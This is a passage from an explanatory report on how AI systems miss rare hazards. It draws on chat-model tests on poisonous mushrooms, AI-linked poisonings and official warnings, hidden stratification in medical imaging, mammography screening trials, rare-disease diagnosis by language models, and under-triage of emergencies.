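Because people who use a chat service don't normally ask for a list of Latin names, Quesma's follow-up asked an ordinary question ("What mushroom is that?") and let the models answer as they liked. It showed nine models 360 photographs of the 19 poisonous species, which produced 3,240 answers. Only one answer gave a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one without any warning. In that answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash called a brown roll-rim, which can kill, a shiitake. Quesma singled out four more errors that included some caution, two by Claude Fable 5.1 on the chestnut dapperling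 and two by Claude Sonnet 5 on the yellow knight.

The models were no better at naming species when they answered freely than when they were forced to guess. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct species in 32 per cent of its free answers, compared with 54 per cent of its forced guesses, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 36 per cent when forced to 28 per cent when free. Part of this drop is caution, because a model that answers freely may stop at the genus. Most other models scored about the same either way. The safety of the free answers therefore came almost entirely from their warnings, which users won't see if an app displays only the name.

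A warning that comes with nearly every answer cannot tell the user which answers are wrong. Requests for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside or a spore print, carry a little more information:

| Model | Asked for more evidence when wrong (%) | Asked for more evidence when right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 94 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 100 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 98 | 71 |
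| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81 | 32 |

Every model was more likely to request further evidence when its identification was wrong, so the models could detect doubtful answers to some extent. Claude Sonnet 5 was about three times as likely to request it after a wrong name as after a right one. GPT-6 Astra requested it almost every time, so its requests reveal little about any one mushroom, but they always gave the user a reason to look further. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best at naming species but the worst at requesting evidence, and up to 7 per cent of its answers about poisonous mushrooms gave the wrong species without a request.

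These results are encouraging, but Quesma asked only what the mushroom was. A picker may instead ask whether it is poisonous or how to cook it, and a question that assumes the mushroom is food might get a different answer. The test also did not measure whether people would follow the models' answers.

### How untrained people compare

Chat models compare better with the general public than with mycologists. *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills* (Schanz and Remmele, 2026) tested 747 adults in Germany, recruited to resemble the country's population, on colour pictures of 12 common native species. Participants named an average of two (16.7 per cent), even though a correct genus was enough, and a quarter could not name any.

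The German participants judged edibility correctly in 36 per cent of cases, but many of the other answers were "don't know". When they did give a judgement, it was correct 73 per cent of the time. They called 29 per cent of the toxic or inedible mushrooms edible, which is worse than the 12 per cent for the best Gemini models in the first Quesma test and somewhat better than Qwen3.8 27B. The comparison is only rough, since the species and pictures were different, the Germans could decline to answer, and their figure includes mushrooms that are merely bitter.

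For the death cap, 67.9 per cent of participants were either wrong or unsure about edibility. The paper's discussion describes this as two-thirds of people judging it edible, but the figure does not support that claim because it includes everyone who answered "unknown", which is a safe response to a death cap.

People also seem to err towards familiar species, much as the models do. Only 11.2 per cent of participants were wrong or unsure about the fly agaric, which is common in picture books, compared with 76 per cent for the brain mushroom (a false morel) and for a poisonous coral mushroom. Some mistook the death cap for a field mushroom, one of the three species that participants recognised most often. Schanz and Remmele offer another explanation, that people treat bright colours as a sign of poison and dull ones as a sign that a mushroom is edible. A model might learn a similar association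 from captions, but the errors above can be explained without it.

The study also suggests how an app that identifies mushrooms more accurately than the average person could still increase poisonings. More than half the participants had never gathered mushrooms, and the most common reason, given by 34 per cent of the whole sample, was that they did not know enough. This lack of knowledge protects them by keeping them from picking. If an app persuades some of them to start, its errors add to the number of poisonings, even if it makes fewer errors than they would have made alone.

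### Poisonings and official warnings

Several poisonings have been linked to a program's specific answer. Apart from the Guizhou case at the start, the clearest case from 2026 happened in Zhejiang, in eastern China. 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) ("He used AI to check for poisonous mushrooms and ended up in intensive care") reports that a man asked an AI tool about some wild mushrooms, was told they were non-toxic, and cooked them. He suffered acute kidney failure and a breakdown of muscle tissue. The article names neither the tool nor the species, so it is impossible to tell whether the cause was the species' rarity in the training data, a bad photograph or something else.

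The article also reports a test of several AI tools on one mushroom photograph. Some called the mushroom poisonous, some named only a genus and some explained how to identify it, but all added safety advice. This agrees with Quesma's results and makes the Zhejiang case harder to explain. The man may have used a different kind of tool, asked a different question or ignored a warning.

The same article describes a woman in Hong Kong who found a strange little crab in a seafood dish her family had cooked. An AI tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the dish away. Cases like hers rarely make the news because no one is poisoned, so reported poisonings can't be used to estimate how often these tools are right.

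In July, 新浪网's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026), a republished local food-safety notice, described poisonings in several parts of China after people checked wild mushrooms with AI. Disease-control offices in many places warned the public against using AI to decide whether a mushroom is edible. Some of these reports may concern the same family as the Guizhou story. *Using AI to spot edible mushrooms could kill you* (Hunter, 2024) mentions older cases in the United States, where an Oregon family went to hospital in 2015 and an Ohio man became seriously ill in 2022, both after an app misidentified their mushrooms.

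In France, the link between AI and a surge in mushroom poisonings is so far only a suspicion. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) reported on 21 October that Anses, the national food and health safety agency, had counted 700 poisonings since September. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) gives 211 cases for October in the south-western region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine alone, where the health authorities advised people not to use recognition apps at all. Leduc's headline attributes the surge to AI, but according to *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026), the specialists who monitor poisonings only suspected that it came from people using AI to identify species.

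The totals cannot confirm this suspicion, though it is reasonable. More people also go into the woods in a good mushroom season, and California's unusually high number of poisonings, described earlier, shows how much seasons can differ. Some victims never identified a mushroom at all. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) notes that poisonous species also reach people through markets, street vendors and restaurants, especially in China and Southeast Asia. This medical review accepts that apps may help doctors assess suspected poisonings, but not that they can replace an expert.

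Calls to poison centres are even harder to interpret than confirmed cases. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) ("Is it serious to eat something mouldy?") reports that thousands of people have called French poison centres since the summer because an AI answer alarmed them. AI can therefore increase calls without causing any poisonings. In the Australian state of Victoria, the poison centre took more than 400 calls about mushrooms in 2025, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. Nearly half concerned children under five, who presumably had not used an app to identify the mushrooms.

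South Korea's Rural Development Administration and Forest Service advised people not to rely on chat models or photo apps to identify wild mushrooms, and pointed out that only 17 per cent of the country's native mushrooms are confirmed as edible. The OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists this as a hazard rather than an incident because no poisoning had been reported.

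Poison centres could replace much of the suspicion with evidence by asking every caller whether a program had named the mushroom and, if so, recording which program and its exact output. If they also kept the photograph and had an expert identify the leftovers, researchers could run the same photograph through the same program and see which of the four faults had caused the error.

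## Evidence from medical images and written cases

Hospitals can often check a program's answer against a biopsy or a later scan, so medicine has better evidence on missed hazards than foraging does. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a program may recognise the common kinds but miss a rare one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Tests on mushrooms rarely measure this form of the problem. If nobody has labelled the subtypes separately, recall for the whole label can be high even when the program fails on the most dangerous subtype. This is more dangerous because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones.

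### Rare subtypes within one label

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a program that finds hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It found 98.1 per cent of 643 fractures. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The program found only 91.1 per cent of cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. These made up 13 per cent of all the fractures but about 7 of the 12 that the program missed. It also found only 90 per cent of the 38 fractures that were hard to see.

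Rarity does not explain all of this. The smallest group by location had only 29 fractures, yet the program found about 96 per cent of them. In another test, on X-rays of arms and legs labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a program did worst on worn joints, the most common subtype examined. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray above a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for X-rays with metal plates or screws, which were fairly rare but easy to see. For worn joints it was only 0.76. The signs of wear are subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60 per cent of these X-rays as abnormal.

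The most worrying failure involved pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a program trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the errors and found that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

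Four-fifths of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so they dominated the overall result. These patients were already being treated, and a pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated. The program had apparently learned to recognise the drain, and it worked worst for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

Correcting for class frequencies would not solve this, because it would raise the pneumothorax score by the same amount whether or not the X-ray showed a drain. Repeating the pneumothorax X-rays in training would not help much either, because most of them show drains. A developer would need to label X-rays with and without drains separately, or collect more X-rays taken before treatment.

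Finding such groups takes a lot of expert time, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried sorting the pneumothorax X-rays into clusters automatically, using the program's own features. Only 17 per cent of the X-rays in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84 per cent in one with few errors, so anyone comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the drains. The same method revealed little about the bone X-rays. Training methods that protect the worst-performing group usually require someone to define the groups first, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a way to find the groups when the patient records that would define them are missing.

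### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin pictures that many researchers use to train classifiers, is another case in which the rarest class is harmless. That class is dermatofibroma, a benign lump, with 115 pictures. The collection has 6,705 pictures of moles and 1,113 of melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. This ratio of about six to one is much lower than in everyday life, but it would still push a classifier towards labelling doubtful pictures as moles. Hidden stratification is possible here too, because a few melanomas have little or no dark pigment and look quite unlike the rest.

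Chest X-rays allow a more detailed comparison by frequency. In the CXR-LT challenges, held in 2023, 2024 and 2026, teams try to detect many findings, most of them rare, and one X-ray can show several. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest. Teams trained their models on 142,928 X-rays from a Spanish hospital, with labels extracted automatically from the written reports. The main test covered 30 categories and used 1,400 X-rays whose labels radiologists had reviewed.

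The challenge scored average precision. For each finding, this ranks all the test X-rays by the program's score. At each X-ray that really shows the finding, it takes the share of X-rays ranked that high or higher that also show it, and then averages these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1. Dong and colleagues grouped the results by how common the findings were:

| Frequency of the finding | Winner | Second | Third | Sixth |
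|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.835 | 0.780 |
| Common (over 10%) | 0.734 | 0.736 | 0.695 | 0.568 |
| Medium (1–10%) | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.424 | 0.281 |
| Rare (0.1–1%) | 0.468 | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.157 |
| Very rare (under 0.1%) | 0.826 | 0.328 | 0.381 | 0.038 |

Scores mostly fall as findings become rarer. The winner's score for very rare findings is a striking exception, but it probably depends on a handful of X-rays. On hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around a lung), the winner scored 1.000 and the other five teams scored between 0.003 and 0.167. If only one X-ray shows a finding, average precision is 1 divided by that X-ray's rank, so these scores fit a test with a single case, which the winner ranked first and another team ranked sixth. The very rare group appears to contain six findings, so ranking that X-ray sixth would have lowered the winner's average for the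 group to about 0.69.

Some very rare findings were also much easier than others. The top three teams scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on the azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the lung, but 0.61, 0.14 and 0.44 on pneumothorax. No team scored above 0.13 on masses, which can be lung cancers. All but one scored above 0.9 on medical devices such as pacemakers, which stand out on an X-ray.

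The choice of threshold caused many misses as well. The winner's AUC averaged 0.93, so it usually ranked X-rays with a finding above those without it. Yet at the fixed threshold used for scoring, its recall averaged only 30 per cent, with a precision of 59 per cent. The third-placed team had worse rankings but a recall of 51 per cent and a precision of 44 per cent. A lower threshold would have let the winner catch more findings, at the cost of more false alarms. The fifth-placed team trained with the margin loss LDAM and class-balanced sampling, both intended to help rare classes, and had a recall of only 6 per cent. (The teams used different networks and training data, so this does not show that the loss was at fault.)

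A second task tested six findings for which the teams had no training labels. The best average precision was 0.43, but this is hard to interpret. The winner scored 0.88 on scoliosis (a curved spine), but about 71 per cent of the test X-rays showed it, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.71. The winner scored 0.02 on infarction (tissue that has died for lack of blood), based on three X-rays.

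### Moving a program to another hospital

Two hospitals can treat the same diseases in very different proportions. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, simulated such differences with 30 public collections of medical images, including X-rays, brain scans and pictures from inside the gut. They trained a network on each collection, then compared its results on a test set with equal class counts with those on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest.

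Godau and colleagues found that the networks' probabilities became less accurate as the class proportions became less equal. Dividing all the logits by one number did not fix this. Also adding an offset for each class, fitted using the new proportions, kept the probabilities accurate, even when the researchers deliberately supplied slightly wrong proportions. In the 24 collections with two classes, this correction reduced errors by an average of 25 per cent. Thresholds tuned on the original data did not suit the new proportions.

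This is strong evidence that the label-shift correction works when only the proportions change. It is weaker evidence about missed disease, because the 25 per cent figure counts misses and false alarms equally. Few researchers seem to make any such correction. Godau and colleagues found 53 recent papers that used the same data, and only one mentioned recalibrating the model.

Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, took a model trained at a New York hospital and tested it on 45,878 patients at a hospital in Boston. The model uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate the probability that a patient has each of 11 heart conditions and the probability that they have at least one.

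The model greatly overestimated the probability of rare conditions. Fluid around the heart affected 0.6 per cent of the Boston patients, but the model gave it an average probability of 39 per cent. The figures in New York were 1.3 and 40 per cent, so a change of hospital does not explain the error. The conditions differed more than sixtyfold in frequency in the training data, yet the model's last layer gave them all nearly the same starting score. Giving rare conditions extra weight in training would produce this pattern. Such weighting leaves the ranking of patients intact, but a doctor who took the 39 per cent literally would think the condition far more likely than it was.

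Otabor and colleagues restored the training frequencies by adding each condition's log-odds to its score, which is logit adjustment in reverse. The correction needed no data from Boston. On the New York test set, it reduced the average gap between predicted and true frequency from 25 percentage points to 1.4. In Boston, the overestimate for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, fell from 35 points to less than 1. But the model still gave fluid around the heart an average probability of about 2.2 per cent, nearly four times the true rate.

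The correction could not restore the model's ability to distinguish patients with the disease from those without it. For aortic stenosis, the AUC was 0.86 in New York and stayed at 0.78 in Boston after the correction. Something other than the frequency of the disease must have differed between the two cities, such as the mix of patients or the way the hospitals recorded the condition.

### People also miss rare targets

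In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for a target in a picture miss it far more often when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security staff. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when at most a tenth of the pictures contain one.

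This effect resembles a skewed prior in a classifier but arises differently. A radiologist who misses a rare tumour may know what it looks like and recognise it at once when a colleague points it out. The effect also depends on how often targets have appeared recently, so it can change within a single session, whereas a classifier keeps the prior it learned in training until someone corrects or retrains it.

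Researchers explain the human effect in several ways. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, treat it as a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target, which is much like raising a classifier's warning threshold. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of pictures and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. A classifier has no equivalent of this, because the score it gives an X-ray doesn't depend on how many it has already processed that day.

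The remedies for people and classifiers also differ. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect in people, including having two people search together and making them respond more slowly. The only method that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and telling people whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. Showing extra targets to a classifier already in use doesn't change it, though developers can add extra cases before or during training. Because people and classifiers miss rare things for partly different reasons, each may catch some of what the other misses.

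### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a program must miss whatever is rare. Radiologists find cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 women screened. In a Swedish trial, a computer randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening supported by an AI program called Transpara. The table combines results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*:

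| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (%) | 80.5 | 73.8 |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (%) | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

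Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of cancers found at screening. It rose by almost 7 percentage points without an increase in the rate of false alarms, and radiologists did 44 per cent less reading. The number of cancers found later, between screenings, was 12 per cent lower, but chance could explain that difference. Not all of these later cancers were avoidable misses. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite earlier research that found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only about 20 to 30 per cent of such cases. In many of the others, the mammogram may not have shown enough to make a diagnosis.

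The data used to build Transpara helps explain the result, because cancer was much more common in it than among the women screened. Transpara's makers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries and marked more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, or roughly one for every 20 examinations. That is about ten times the share in screening. They included earlier mammograms on which a cancer was visible but radiologists had missed it. The total number of cancers matters even more than their share, because 10,000 examples give a network many chances to learn what cancers look like. The trial is therefore evidence that a classifier can detect a hazard that is rare in use, but it provides little evidence about hazards with only a few training examples.

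The program also gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 rather than choosing the more probable label. Its makers set the scores so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each level. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program marked suspicious areas on the images when the score was 8 or higher. It also flagged the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

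Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have a cancer it could find. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 87 to 90 per cent of cancers found at screening had a score of 10. About 53 of the 60 would be among the 1,000 women with that score, so even among them only about one woman in 19 would have cancer. A program that gave each woman the more probable label would label nearly all of them healthy. Ranking the women and sending the top tenth for a closer look avoids this, even if the program's probabilities are wrong, provided it ranks the women well.

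Such thresholds need checking in each new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a mammography program that at first flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one screening service and 12.3 per cent at another. The first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. After about two weeks, researchers used the new data to reset the thresholds, and the program's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 per cent. The number of women flagged is a useful early check because it is available at once, whereas a missed cancer may take years to appear.

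The Swedish trial tested radiologists working with the program. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested the program alone on mammograms from 15,356 women in Germany, using what the manufacturer says is the same algorithm. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the program's result. Together, the radiologists and the program found 115 cancers. The program flagged 102 of them, or 89 per cent, and an average radiologist flagged about 76 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, because the study counted only cancers that the program or a radiologist had detected.

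The results by type of cancer may reflect hidden stratification. The program found 53 of 59 cancers of a generally slow-growing type, and the average radiologist found 40. Of 12 triple-negative cancers, which are more aggressive, the program found 8 and the average radiologist found 10. With only 12 cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. All nine invasive cancers that only the program found were of the slow-growing type.

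The Swedish results are more reassuring. Gommers and colleagues report that 43 of the cancers found between screenings in the AI group were of the more aggressive types, compared with 59 in the other group. They did not test this difference statistically, but it gives no sign that the program led radiologists to overlook aggressive cancers. Perhaps the radiologists caught the ones it missed. Lehnen and colleagues estimated that replacing one of two radiologists with the program would have found ten more cancers but missed four or five that had been detected, so the results depend partly on who reads alongside the program.

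### Language models and rare diseases

A language model that diagnoses from a written description can also have learned too little about a rare disease. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models lists of findings, such as seizures and short stature, from 2,000 patients whose diagnoses doctors had confirmed. Eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers put the right disease first in about 40 per cent of cases when that disease affected at least 1 person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, the best of them did so in 4.6 per cent of cases.

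Larger models did much better. Versions of DeepSeek-V4, a large model, ranked the right disease first for 15.8 to 22.4 per cent of the patients with the rarest diseases. A simple program that compares a patient's findings with expert-written profiles of 8,553 diseases did slightly better, at 25.6 per cent, although the gap was small enough to be chance. The program has profiles even for diseases that people seldom write about, so it doesn't need to learn from repeated mentions.

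The small models were also badly overconfident on the rarest diseases. Better confidence figures would help only a little, as Jiang and colleagues show with a simple limit. If a model is right in a share p of all cases and answers only a share c of them, then

accuracy on the cases it answers ≤ min(1, p/c).

Abstaining can remove wrong answers but not add correct ones, so a model that is right in 4.6 per cent of cases and answers only the 10 per cent it is most sure of can be right in at most 46 per cent of the cases it answers, even if those include every case it would get right.

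Jiang and colleagues tested whether the gap arises because rare diseases seldom appear in training text. When they compared diseases that writers mention about equally often, the gap between rarer and less rare ones hardly changed, but they had too few matched pairs to rule out this explanation. Giving every disease equal weight, instead of every patient, shrank the fall in accuracy to between two- and sixfold, so some of the difference comes from a few diseases with many patients in the collection.

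Other studies also found that models have trouble with rare diseases. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) simulated conversations in which a doctor takes the history of a patient with one of 575 rare diseases. GPT-4o, then a leading model, included the right disease among its five suggestions 56.8 per cent of the time. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* found four models strong on a common lung disease and much weaker on a rare disease that affects several organs. Adding clinical details step by step helped with the rare disease, but the models still weighed the evidence poorly once they had all of it. The study compared only one disease of each kind, and the rare one may be harder to diagnose for reasons other than its rarity.

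Like REPAIR's results on rare diseases, these figures measure only how often a model is right. They do not show how often it suggests a common, mild condition when the patient needs urgent treatment.

### Emergencies with ordinary symptoms

Tests of triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, come closer to measuring missed hazards. In this work, under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 short cases and varied details such as the patient's sex, race and access to care, which gave 960 answers. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

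| Care the patient needed | Right level chosen (%) | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35 | All too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93 | – |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77 | – |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48 | All not urgent enough |

The table covers only cases with a single correct triage level. Cases at either end of the scale can be misjudged in only one direction, so some drift towards the middle is unavoidable. Even so, under-triage in 52 per cent of emergencies is alarming. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that training data may contain too few cases at the extremes, but they did not test this.

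The 52 per cent comes from only two medical situations, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each was described with and without test results. The service under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers but ketoacidosis in only 5 of 32. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, it got all 128 answers right. The service seems to have handled obvious emergencies well and at least one less obvious emergency badly.

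Asthma and diabetes are both common, and the service had the relevant facts. In the asthma case, its answer mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign of failing breathing. It then said that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure, and advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. Most people with wheezing do not need an emergency department, so the advice could be explained by a prior that favours the ordinary outcome, or by a decision rule that gives too little weight to the harm of being wrong.

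Adding test results made the ketoacidosis answers worse. All 16 answers sent the patient to the emergency department when no results were given, but 5 of 16 did not when results were included, and some of those 5 described the figures as reassuring. A mildly abnormal result can look like a reason to wait. For mild illnesses, however, test results reduced over-triage from 95 to 34 per cent. Reassurance from family or friends also changed some answers, mostly towards less urgent care, in cases where doctors would accept either of two levels of care.

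The balance of errors differs from model to model. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 answers from each of three chat models about breathing problems. A third of the answers concerned high-risk cases:

| Model | Under-triage, high-risk cases (%) | Under-triage, all cases (%) | Over-triage, all cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
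| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 22 | 13.3 | 7.3 |

ChatGPT-5.5 overstated and understated urgency about equally often, while the other two models more often understated it. Newer versions of all three may behave differently. The models that did worse also more often missed warning signs in high-risk cases, so lowering the threshold for sending people to hospital would probably not fix every error.

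Other tools tend to over-warn. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates of 2 to 17 per cent and over-triage rates of 8 to 29 per cent. None of the studies reported serious harm caused by a tool, but the review covers several kinds of tool and the studies defined under-triage differently. The evidence so far does not support a general claim that medical AI either underestimates or overestimates danger.

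Written cases are also tidier than real patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven language models' decisions with doctors' decisions on 39,375 patients at a Greek emergency department. The best models chose the same level of urgency as the doctors in 61.7 per cent of cases, well below the 89 per cent accuracy that six models achieved on 50 written cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. The two studies used different models and scales, so tidy descriptions alone cannot explain the gap. Half of the urology cases were emergencies, a far higher share than among people who ask a chat service about a symptom. A model that classified every urology case as an emergency would have missed no emergencies and been 50 per cent accurate.
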